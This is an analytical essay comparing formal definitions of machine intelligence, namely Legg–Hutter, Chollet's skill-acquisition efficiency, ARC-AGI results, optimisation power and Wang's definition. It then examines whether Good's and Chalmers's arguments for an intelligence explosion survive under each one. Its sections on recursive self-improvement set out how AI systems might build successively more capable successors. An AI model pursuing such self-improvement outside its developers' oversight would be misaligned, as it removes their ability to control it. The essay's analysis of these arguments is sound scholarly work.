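Suppose there are only two environments: a simple game with a complexity of 2, and the task "write a better learning program", with a complexity of 5. Agent A earns 0.9 in the game and 0.1 in the programming task, while agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0. On another reference machine, the two complexities might be swapped.

| Reference machine | Agent | Contribution of the game | Contribution of the programming task | Score |
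|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225 | 0.1 × 1/32 ≈ 0.003 | 0.228 |
| First | B | 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125 | 1.0 × 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 0.156 |
| Second | A | 0.9 × 1/32 ≈ 0.028 | 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025 | 0.053 |
| Second | B | 0.5 × 1/32 ≈ 0.016 | 1.0 × 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.266 |

On the first machine A is the more intelligent agent, even though B is perfect at writing learning programs and A is nearly useless at it, because a perfect result on that task adds only 1/32 of a point to an agent's score. On the second machine B scores much higher, although neither agent has changed. The complexities could differ like this if the second machine had built-in instructions for machine learning, much as some programming languages come with libraries for it. A short program could then describe the programming task, while the game might need a longer one.

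Any universal machine, meaning one that can run every possible program, can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of an interpreter. This hardly matters when comparing very long strings, but in the Legg–Hutter score K is an exponent, so a change of 10 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024. If switching machines can change each K by up to 10 bits, one agent's score could fall by a factor of 1,024 while another's rises by the same factor. An agent is therefore certain to keep its lead only if its score is more than about a million times the other's.

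Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of reference machine could change the ranking of agents, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the effect can be severe. The paper takes the version of AIXI built for one reference machine and defines an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", the maximum reward forever. A different reference machine can give this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. Under that machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that begins with a different action scores at least 0.999.

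Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

An agent that only predicts can overcome a bad choice of machine by learning. It sees what happens next whatever it predicted, so a different machine adds only a limited number of errors. But an agent that acts can miss the evidence it needs because of the actions it chooses. Suppose AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from some routine leads to hell. While it follows the routine, it observes exactly what it would observe if there were no hell. It could discover its mistake only by breaking the routine, which it considers too dangerous unless it expects almost no reward from following it.

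### Attempts to fix the ranking

One response is to allow only natural reference machines. Legg and Hutter expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, but found that the calculation has no stable solution. Another proposal is to require a short interpreter between each candidate and a trusted machine, but that leaves the problem of choosing the trusted machine.

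The heaven-and-hell examples are contrived, and no one would choose those machines to measure intelligence. But in the example with two environments, neither task was contrived, and a difference of three bits was enough to reverse the ranking. This milder problem is more troubling for arguments about self-improvement, because the value given to the ability to build AI could differ between two reasonable machines.

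The preference for simplicity is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the score. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing which explanation to believe, so it doesn't establish which successes matter. Someone could prefer simple explanations and still care more about an agent's performance in one complicated environment, such as a research laboratory, than in a thousand simple games.

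A more practical reply is to count only tasks that people care about. *From AGI to ASI* suggests excluding tasks outside "current and future human interest" or giving them less weight. Excluding tasks entirely would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks, which makes the score easy to calculate.

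As with any set of tests, whoever chooses and weights the tasks then largely determines the ranking. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that once someone restricts the tasks, the definition's substance comes entirely from that restriction, and an agent is general only relative to those tasks. This is a good objection to calling the result universal intelligence, but a weaker objection to using a list of tasks, because critics can inspect the list and argue about its weights.

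The reference machine can also be one that already contains human knowledge. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a language model as the machine and prompts as its programs. The test gives a model a sequence to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". A language model needs only a short prompt, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", whereas a program for a bare machine would have to contain the countries' names and their order. A prompt counts for more bits the less probability the model assigns it after seeing the sequence. The test replaces K with a computable relative, Levin's Kt, which also counts running time. It does this by adding the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in following the prompt.

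Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. They did worse on items with a higher estimated Kt (a rank correlation of −0.79), and their results broadly agreed with the Epoch Capabilities Index (a correlation of 0.76). The method can also produce questions that are too hard for any current model but have verified answers. It still requires choosing a reference machine, and another language model would give somewhat different complexities. The test also covers only part of what Legg and Hutter meant by intelligence, because continuing a sequence doesn't involve acting on an environment.

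### Google DeepMind's definitions

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind published in 2026 with both Legg and Hutter among its authors, uses the score to place three kinds of system on one continuum:

- **AGI** performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI)** outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every area of human activity.
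- **Universal AI** is AIXI, the theoretical endpoint, which real systems can only approximate.

The paper compares an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI should reliably do better than they would, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is restricted because, without some such limit, humans given enough time could in principle match an ASI at anything by building one and having it do the task. A definition based on performance therefore has to specify how much it allows humans to build better systems.

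The paper states that it does not use the score literally. It doesn't calculate a score for any system or say what score would count as AGI, and its working definitions of AGI and ASI are comparisons with humans. The score gives a reason to think that intelligence has no natural stopping point at human level, but it does not show that any practical method of building AI will get far beyond that level.

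The paper also warns against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no experience, while a trained model has already learned from a large part of the internet. The right comparison is between AIXI and the model's architecture and training algorithm, judged by the total reward each earns while learning. One could also compare the trained model with a version of AIXI that has seen the same data. The model might still do better on a particular benchmark, but AIXI would eventually overtake it as the range of tasks broadened.

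This distinction also affects what counts as self-improvement. Suppose an AI system helps its developers select better training data for the next model. The next model may perform much better than the last, but the training algorithm is the same, so the algorithm's score hasn't changed. If the system instead discovers a better training algorithm, that algorithm can have a higher score before it is run on any data.

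### What the score implies about self-improvement

The score includes building AI systems among its tasks, provided that a computer could simulate the work, but it may give that work almost no weight. A program less than four characters long can describe a 30-bit environment, and an agent that failed completely in that environment would lose less than a billionth of a point. A realistic simulation of AI research, with its computers, data and experiments, would surely need a far longer program. Many different environments involve building AI, but nobody knows their combined weight. An agent could therefore become far better at AI research with almost no change in its score, or raise its score considerably by getting better at simple games.

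Unlike IQ or the scale in *A Definition of AGI*, this scale extends well beyond human level, up to AIXI. It also gives an agent a score that doesn't depend on how others perform. Ratios between scores are harder to interpret, partly because even an agent that acts at random earns some reward. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose weights that give the random agent a score of 1/2. Since every score is below 1, no agent could then be twice as intelligent as one that acts at random. Because the scale has a maximum, the score also can't keep growing by a fixed proportion forever.

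Under Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent can't become more intelligent by learning or modifying itself. Their formula treats the agent as π, which specifies what it does after every possible history, so its score already includes everything it will ever learn. If the agent rewrites its own code halfway through its life, its later behaviour is still part of the same π, and its score stays the same. The formula also treats the agent as separate from its environment, so nothing in the environment can damage or rebuild it. Only building a better successor can count as an increase in intelligence, because the successor is a new agent with a different π and can have a higher score.

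Finally, a self-improving system could not use the exact score as its evaluator, because the score is incomputable. Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent is an AGI. This applies even when the agent is checking itself, so Majumdar considers any plan for recursive self-improvement ill-posed if it relies on such a check. But a self-improving system needs only good evidence that one version is better than another, not a method that is right about every possible agent. Companies already use such evidence to choose between models.

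Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by generating random programs, treating them as environments and testing the agent in each. This could evaluate agents on simple tasks, but it would be a poor measure of their ability to do AI research. If environments were sampled in proportion to their weights, a particular 30-bit environment would come up about once in a billion draws.

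## Can intelligence be defined as efficiency?

The Legg–Hutter score does not account for the resources a system uses. AIXI gets the highest score only because its definition allows it unlimited computation, and a chess program that needs a warehouse of computers scores the same as one that plays equally well on a phone. Several researchers have instead defined intelligence as a kind of efficiency, meaning what a system achieves relative to the inputs it uses. They disagree about which inputs to count: prior knowledge, practice, time or computing power.

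### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills. He separates the intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces. When a company trains a neural network to play a game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is a skill program. Similarly, if an engineer writes a program that solves one type of IQ puzzle, the intelligence belongs to the engineer, and the program is only a record of the result.

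The definition has four terms besides skill:

- **Scope** is the set of tasks that count, each with a value that someone has to choose.
- **Priors** are what the system already knows about a task before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant information the system receives during training. Repeating what it has already learned adds nothing.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far a good solution in the test differs from the simplest program that would have done best in training, leaving aside what the system knew at the start.

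Chollet measures the last three with Kolmogorov complexity, as fractions of the shortest program that does the task well enough. If that program is 1,000 bits long and the system's starting state already supplies 200 of them, its priors are 0.2. Each task then contributes, roughly:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the scope. Suppose three systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1:

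| System | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Solution built in | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

All three systems perform equally well, but the fast learner is twice as intelligent as the slow one on this task, and the third shows no intelligence.

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar term. Suppose a system learns to label points on a line from two examples, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The shortest rule that fits both is "true if greater than zero". If the test point is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", this rule fails. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that a system must prepare for situations it hasn't met, and that the simplest account of the past may not be enough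 for this. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's paper, is sceptical, and its writer had never heard of anyone measuring generalisation.

Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of a single scale for all possible agents. He thinks human intelligence is specialised, much as human bodies are. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. He therefore recommends comparing two systems only on tasks that both can learn, at the same level of skill and with similar priors. On his view, machines could still learn more efficiently than people or over a broader scope.

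### Buying skill with data

Chollet separates intelligence from skill mainly because developers can raise a program's skill by supplying more data. For example, a program could play a video game by storing situations, each with a good action, and repeating the action from whichever stored situation is most similar to the current one. With enough stored situations, it can master any game that supplies unlimited practice, but it never gets better at handling situations unlike those it has stored. Extra data raises its skill, but it also increases the experience term and makes less of the test new to the program.

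His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines, because a person can't practise for 45,000 years. Chollet accepts that extensive training is a good strategy for someone who only wants the skill.

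### The ARC-AGI tests

To put the definition into practice, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, and applies it to a new grid. The small number of examples limits the test-taker's experience of each puzzle. Chollet limited the role of priors by using no language and relying only on ideas that people seem to have from birth, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Some puzzles are kept private so that developers can't prepare for them.

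The benchmark score is the percentage of puzzles solved, not a value of Chollet's formula. He acknowledged in 2019 that the benchmark didn't quantify generalisation difficulty, and that nobody had shown its scores predicted success at anything else.

At the time, no machine-learning method seemed able to make progress on it. Models have since nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1 and its two successors. The human results below are from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the model scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, as of 20 November 2026.

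| Version | Task | Human results | Best model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Grid puzzles | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder grid puzzles | At least two people solved each puzzle | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | People could solve every game | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. Soon after its release in March 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 scored 99.95 per cent in September. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, doesn't state in this table which scaffold each model used, and scaffolds can greatly affect the score.

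ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier versions, because it counts how many actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game. The organisers had expected models to need many more actions than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning, used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and about 52 per cent fewer on average. With another scaffold, Astra wrote its own software for each game, producing what Chollet calls skill programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols.

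These results undermine Chollet's 2019 view that deep learning produced systems much like the lookup program, although he allowed that descendants of deep learning might generalise better. They don't show that Astra is more intelligent than a person by his definition, because the action count covers only experience within the game. His formula also counts everything the system knew beforehand, and a language model begins with knowledge from a vast amount of text. Chollet advised against using such a test on systems with more priors than it assumes. People also bring years of experience to the games, but nobody has measured either side's priors in bits, so the full comparison can't yet be made.

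The answer also depends on which resource the system saves. Astra used actions economically, but its best run cost about $19,000. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, so that is at least $139 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Chollet recognised efficiency in computation, time and energy as reasonable alternatives to his own measure, and a system could improve on one measure while getting worse on another.

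A correct answer may also be weak evidence that the model has learned a rule it can reuse. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore tests whether models can apply the same rule in closely related puzzles. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals, while the real world is more open-ended.

### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, focuses on the result a system achieves rather than how it learns. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he measures how unlikely a result at least as good would be by chance. Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted outcomes, and an agent reaches one of the best four, which it likes equally. The probability of doing this at random is 4/1,024, or 1/256. Since 256 is 2⁸, the agent has exerted 8 bits of optimisation power. Each additional bit halves the probability of doing as well by chance.

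The number depends on how someone counts the outcomes. Suppose the four good outcomes are ways for an engine to run, and the other 1,020 are ways for it to fail. Someone who treats every failure as the same outcome counts only five outcomes, four of them good. If the five have equal weight, the same achievement comes to only about 0.3 bits.

Optimisation power also depends on how the agent ranks the outcomes. If the agent preferred 511 other outcomes to the one it reached, its optimisation power was 1 bit. Choosing the preferences afterwards can make any outcome look impressive. For example, any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if we assume that the agent wanted exactly that sequence. To prevent this, Yudkowsky attributes a preference to a system only if doing so helps to predict what happens next.

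A high number of bits doesn't require intelligence. Random guessing would hit the 1-in-256 target after 256 tries on average, and commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure doesn't account for the number of tries. Another commenter pointed out that wealth also helps people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky reserves "intelligence" for "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires success in many areas without using excessive resources. MIRI's working definition, optimisation power divided by resources used, is a version of this.

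A participant in the forum discussion *how to measure optimisation power* replied that the original measure already includes resources, because a system that runs out of time or memory achieves nothing. This accounts for systems that fail, but it doesn't distinguish between two systems that both succeed, even if one uses a thousand times as much computing power.

Dividing by resources does distinguish them, but the result varies with the target. Random guessing takes about 256 tries to achieve 8 bits and 65,536 to achieve 16, so its power per try drops from 0.03 bits to 0.0002, even though the method is the same. A general score would need an average over many goals and environments. MIRI suggests giving more weight to the ones people care about, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

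### Adaptation under scarcity

Pei Wang separates intelligence from skill much as Chollet does. His *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system that meets this definition has limited memory and speed, has to respond in time, and must accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. A sorting program doesn't qualify, because it already has a complete method and enough time to carry it out. AIXI doesn't qualify either, because it has enough resources to consider every possibility.

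Wang defines "adaptation" as using past experience to deal with the future, whether or not it works. If the world changes without warning, a system can adapt sensibly and still fail. Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin argue in a reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), that success at tasks should count for slightly more, as it does when people call animals or human experts intelligent. Their suggestion would also make the definition easier to test, since Wang offers no numerical measure and doubts that a fixed set of problems could provide one.

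Wang thinks the definition rules out "superintelligence", meaning a mind that works on principles beyond human understanding. He also says that nobody can usefully discuss an AI improving its own intelligence until "improving intelligence" has a clear meaning. But he accepts that one system can be more intelligent than another by adapting more efficiently. A machine could therefore far surpass people while following principles they can understand, and most versions of the prediction about self-improvement require only that.

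### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that a machine could not rapidly make itself far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most of those problems have no patterns to learn, unlike problems in the real world. A rule that always gives a coin a 73 per cent chance of landing heads works for only one kind of coin. A rule that estimates the chance from earlier flips soon does nearly as well on that coin and also works on others, while a person can notice repeating sequences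 that both rules miss. Methods can therefore be more or less general without being good at everything. The reply is convincing, and Chollet's 2019 paper also treats generality as a matter of degree.

Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving a brain alone achieves little. He noted that people with exceptionally high IQs don't usually have exceptional power over the world. He repeated the point in the AI Podcast interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, saying that Einstein needed the right problem at the right time as well as a good brain. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are too alike to show what a very different mind could do. He said the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket didn't show that people couldn't reach the Moon.

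Chollet also claimed that no individual can build an AI more intelligent than itself, because AI is the work of a whole civilisation. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself in three days to play Go better than people had learned to in centuries. By Chollet's later definition, this is weak evidence of intelligence, since the program could generate as many practice games as it needed. But it shows that one system can overtake a civilisation at a task where each practice attempt takes little time and computing power. It is less clear whether AI research is such a task, because experiments can take far more of both than a game of Go.

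Finally, Chollet argued that science already improves itself, since better tools lead to better research, but advances at a steady pace because new bottlenecks keep appearing. Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, agreed with parts of the essay but thought that better tools had been accelerating scientific progress. Yudkowsky accepted that recent progress in science looked roughly linear, but blamed bureaucracy and pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy. He also guessed that running AI researchers' minds 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50-fold. So both sides expected bottlenecks but disagreed about how severe they would be. Yudkowsky analysed the returns on extra thinking at greater length elsewhere.

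Only part of this dispute is about the definition. In the interview, Chollet objected that the explosion argument treats intelligence as a property of an isolated brain, like the height of a building. If intelligence belongs to a brain together with its surroundings, a better brain isn't automatically more intelligent. But it might still design better AI, and changing the definition doesn't make that less likely. The bottleneck argument is stronger because it would apply under any definition. However, it is a claim about how fast progress can go, so it needs evidence, and it falls well short of showing that an explosion is impossible.

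### Better skills and better learners

Chollet's definition counts building AI systems only if the chosen scope of tasks includes it. Someone could include AI research and give it a high value, but the ARC-AGI tests contain only puzzles and games. ARC Prize is considering how future benchmarks might evaluate recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky's definition covers AI research as one domain among many, and Wang's requires a system to attempt such research if asked, though not to do it well.

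Chollet's scale extends beyond human level and has meaningful ratios, since a system that needs half as much information to reach the same skill scores twice as high. ARC-AGI percentages stop at 100, although action counts can show improvement beyond the human median. Optimisation power can also rise far beyond human level, but its ratios are easy to misread, because a result worth 16 bits has twice the score of one worth 8 but is 256 times less likely to happen by chance.

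By Chollet's definition, a system becomes more intelligent only if the part that produces skill programs changes, so a better skill program isn't enough. Keeping old skills can lower the score. Suppose the fast learner in the earlier table saves its solutions and then takes a similar task. Its priors might rise from 0.2 to 0.5, the experience it needs might fall from 0.3 to 0.1, and the generalisation difficulty might fall from 0.5 to 0.3. It now learns the task from a third of the experience, but its score drops from 1.0 to 0.5. Chollet avoids this by resetting the system before each task, though he says the framework could be extended to lifelong learning.

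By a standard based on performance, saving those solutions is self-improvement. It may also lead to a gain in intelligence, because one possible skill is designing learning algorithms. A program that had learned this skill from enormous amounts of data would have little or no intelligence in Chollet's sense, but it could still design a system that learned more efficiently than any before it. A low score for learning efficiency therefore doesn't rule out recursive self-improvement.

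Under MIRI's ratio, a program doubles its intelligence if it rewrites itself to do the same work with half the computation. A program that only acquires more computers may achieve more without becoming any more intelligent.

None of these definitions provides a ready-made evaluator. Chollet's formula is incomputable because it uses Kolmogorov complexity, though he suggests that developers could optimise a computable approximation. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems. ARC-AGI scores are easy to obtain, but they can't show which of two versions of a system is better once both score 100 per cent.

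## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion depend on the definition?

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion starts with a definition. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

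### What the word "all" does

If a machine far surpasses people at 99 of 100 intellectual activities, Good's conclusion doesn't follow, because machine design might be the exception. Nor does it follow if the machine surpasses people only at chess. Good was wary of chess results because a program could sometimes beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap. He called this a hollow victory and suggested shuffling the pieces' starting positions to prevent it.

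Good's definition includes machine design, so his argument can't show whether a machine that excels at everything else will also excel at design. Someone would have to check its design ability before calling it ultraintelligent. Good thought that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost, but he gave no reason for that figure.

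Good's statement of the argument also has gaps. A machine could far surpass people at design by producing in a day what takes them ten years, and still be unable to produce anything better than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) closes the first gap by taking "better at designing machines" to mean able to design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed the first such machine, it must then be able to design one more intelligent than itself. But Good compared the machine with individual people, and computers are designed by large teams, so a machine that is better at design than any single engineer might still be worse than the team that built it.

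An explosion also requires many improvements in a row. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reads Good as assuming that the process repeats, with each system better at AI research than the last. The definition supports at most the first improvement, so later ones could shrink until they hardly matter.

### Counting what a system could build

Good didn't specify whether people get credit for what their machines do. *From AGI to ASI* limits its imaginary experts to 2010 technology so that they can't get credit for the work of a superintelligence they build. The same problem arises when comparing machines. Suppose systems A, B and C score 10, 12 and 14 by themselves, and A can build B, which can build C. If the score counts whatever a system could achieve by building others, A can use B to build C, so all three score at least 14. No system can then build one that outscores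 it, so recursive self-improvement is impossible by definition, even if C solves problems that A could never solve alone.

A time limit restores the difference between A and C, but the ranking can depend heavily on the limit. If a team of experts needs eleven years to build a superintelligence, the team gets no credit for it under a ten-year limit, but under a twelve-year limit the team gets credit for almost anything the superintelligence can do.

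*From AGI to ASI* also considers a definition that doesn't depend on what people could build by themselves. Under this definition, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with the help of a large group of people. This could be a much higher bar, because people with AI of their own might keep adding something to the work of a very capable system. The paper prefers the comparison with experts, partly because this definition wrongly suggests that people would have no role left. They would still have to use the system to produce things they considered worthwhile.

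Other definitions rule out an explosion less obviously. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, considers machines that do nothing but list the mathematical truths they know. Alexander measures their intelligence with ordinals, which are numbers that continue past infinity: after 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1. A program that prints nothing represents 0. A program that prints other such programs represents the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs. A machine's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a program. Suppose a designer knows its creation's code, and also knows that the creation lists only truths:

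1. The designer can write a program that prints every ordinal program the creation knows.
2. Because the creation is truthful, the designer knows that each of these programs really does represent an ordinal.
3. The designer's new program therefore represents an ordinal greater than all of them.
4. The designer knows this new program, so it is more intelligent than its creation.

Alexander adds that no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so a chain of machines that each know this much about the next must end, whether or not ordinals measure intelligence. He concludes that an explosion is at least not inevitable.

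The theorem is a weak reason to doubt that real systems could build better ones. It credits the designer with everything it could work out from its creation's code in unlimited time, much as the score in the earlier example credits A with C's results. The theorem also requires the designer to know that its creation is truthful, and developers who train a system on data, instead of writing its knowledge by hand, usually don't know this. Alexander himself describes another way around the theorem, in which two designers each write part of a system and keep their part secret from the other.

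### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers divided Good's argument into premises so that critics would have to specify which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as the average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. People will eventually create AI.
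2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers allows centuries for the arrival of AI and decades for each later step. He adds the condition "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that stops systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. A lack of ability doesn't count, because if it did, the conclusion would be nearly trivial, amounting to the claim that there will be an explosion unless something prevents it.

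Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that people could eventually simulate a brain, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. His second premise depends on people creating AI by a method that they can easily extend. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't produce geniuses by getting better at it. Simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent either. But people can usually improve a computer program or a learning algorithm, so he expects AI+ to follow AI fairly soon.

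The third premise is Good's argument applied repeatedly. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some ratio, such as 1.2. If it can build a system that is more intelligent than itself by at least the same ratio, and each successor can do the same, the sequence eventually reaches AI++. This requires Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring at least proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's ultraintelligent machine was better at design by definition, whereas Chalmers treats the link between intelligence and design as a claim about the world, which could be false.

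The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objects that Chalmers confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. Speech recognisers, for example, had become much better through deep learning without improving deep learning itself. People, too, find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. Walsh is responding to a sentence in which Chalmers predicts that "we" will improve the learning algorithm. Since "we" means people, the objection applies more to the third premise, where machines have to do the designing.

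Yampolskiy answers Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) by citing Chalmers's proof and the proportionality thesis. This is a weak answer because Walsh doubts that thesis. However, Walsh's examples are now dated. Ord mentions AI systems that have found better algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices. So AI can contribute to AI research, though this doesn't show that getting better at other tasks makes a system better at research.

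### The argument without intelligence

Some researchers deny that any single property deserves the name "intelligence". Chalmers therefore also gives a version of the argument that doesn't use the word. It involves three quantities:

- **G** is any ability that can be compared between systems, such as programming ability.
- **G′** is a system's creating capacity, the highest level of G that it can give to a system it builds.
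- **H** is an ability that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning.

Chalmers then defines two ways in which one quantity can rise with another. Each relationship needs to hold only within some class of systems, such as those with a particular architecture.

- **Strict tracking:** G strictly tracks H if a higher G always comes with an H that is higher in at least the same proportion. For any systems *a* and *b* with G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).
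- **Loose tracking:** G loosely tracks H if a high enough G guarantees any level of H, however much G that takes. For every level *y* there is a level *x* such that any system with G above *x* has H above *y*.

Starting from people, G is self-amplifying if people can build a system with more G than they have and G strictly tracks G′ in the systems that follow. If G also loosely tracks H, both G and H will rise far beyond human level unless there is a defeater.

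Suppose the first system has a G of 10 and can build a system with a G of 12. The second system has 1.2 times as much G as its creator, so under strict tracking its creating capacity must be at least 1.2 times as high. Its creator's capacity was 12, so its own is at least 14.4. The third system can build one with a G of at least 17.28. After *n* generations G is at least 10 × 1.2ⁿ, which is more than a hundred times its starting value by generation 26. If H reaches a superhuman level only after G has risen a thousandfold, that happens within 38 generations.

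The table compares this with two cases in which strict tracking fails. In one, the gain halves each time, from 20 per cent to 10, then 5. In the other, the second system has no ability to design.

| Generation | G if each gain is 20% | G if each gain is half the last | G if the second system can't design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 13.2 | No system |
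| 5 | 24.9 | 14.4 | No system |
| 10 | 61.9 | 14.6 | No system |
| 26 | 1,145 | 14.6 | No system |

When the gains halve, every system can still build one better than itself, and systems with more G always have a higher creating capacity, yet G never gets past about 14.6. A positive correlation between test scores and creating capacity would therefore not be enough to establish an explosion. Strict tracking fails in the second generation, because the system with a G of 12 has 1.2 times its creator's G but only 1.1 times its creator's capacity (13.2 against 12). When the second system can't design, the sequence stops regardless of that system's score.

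Strict tracking is sufficient for unlimited growth but not necessary. If each system could build one that scored 2 points more, each gain would be proportionally smaller than the last, but G would still rise a hundredfold in 495 generations. Chalmers also acknowledges that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another.

The proof doesn't determine how long a generation lasts, so 26 generations could take months or centuries. Chalmers expects generations to be short because AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the human brain. He also allows strict tracking to fail eventually, as long as it lasts for enough generations to reach superhuman levels.

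### Obstacles to self-amplification

Chalmers considers several of what he calls structural obstacles, which are reasons why no interesting ability might be self-amplifying. Human intelligence might be close to the maximum possible, or people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He finds both unlikely. It would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the limit, and he thinks people can probably simulate brains and improve on them.

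Walsh points out that, with diminishing returns, a system could improve itself infinitely many times without ever doubling its intelligence, for example if each improvement were half the size of the one before. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar objection in one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that his proof already requires every step to have a minimum size, so a shrinking series doesn't show an error in the logic. He grants that critics can still doubt the premise that the steps will stay that large. He was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it.

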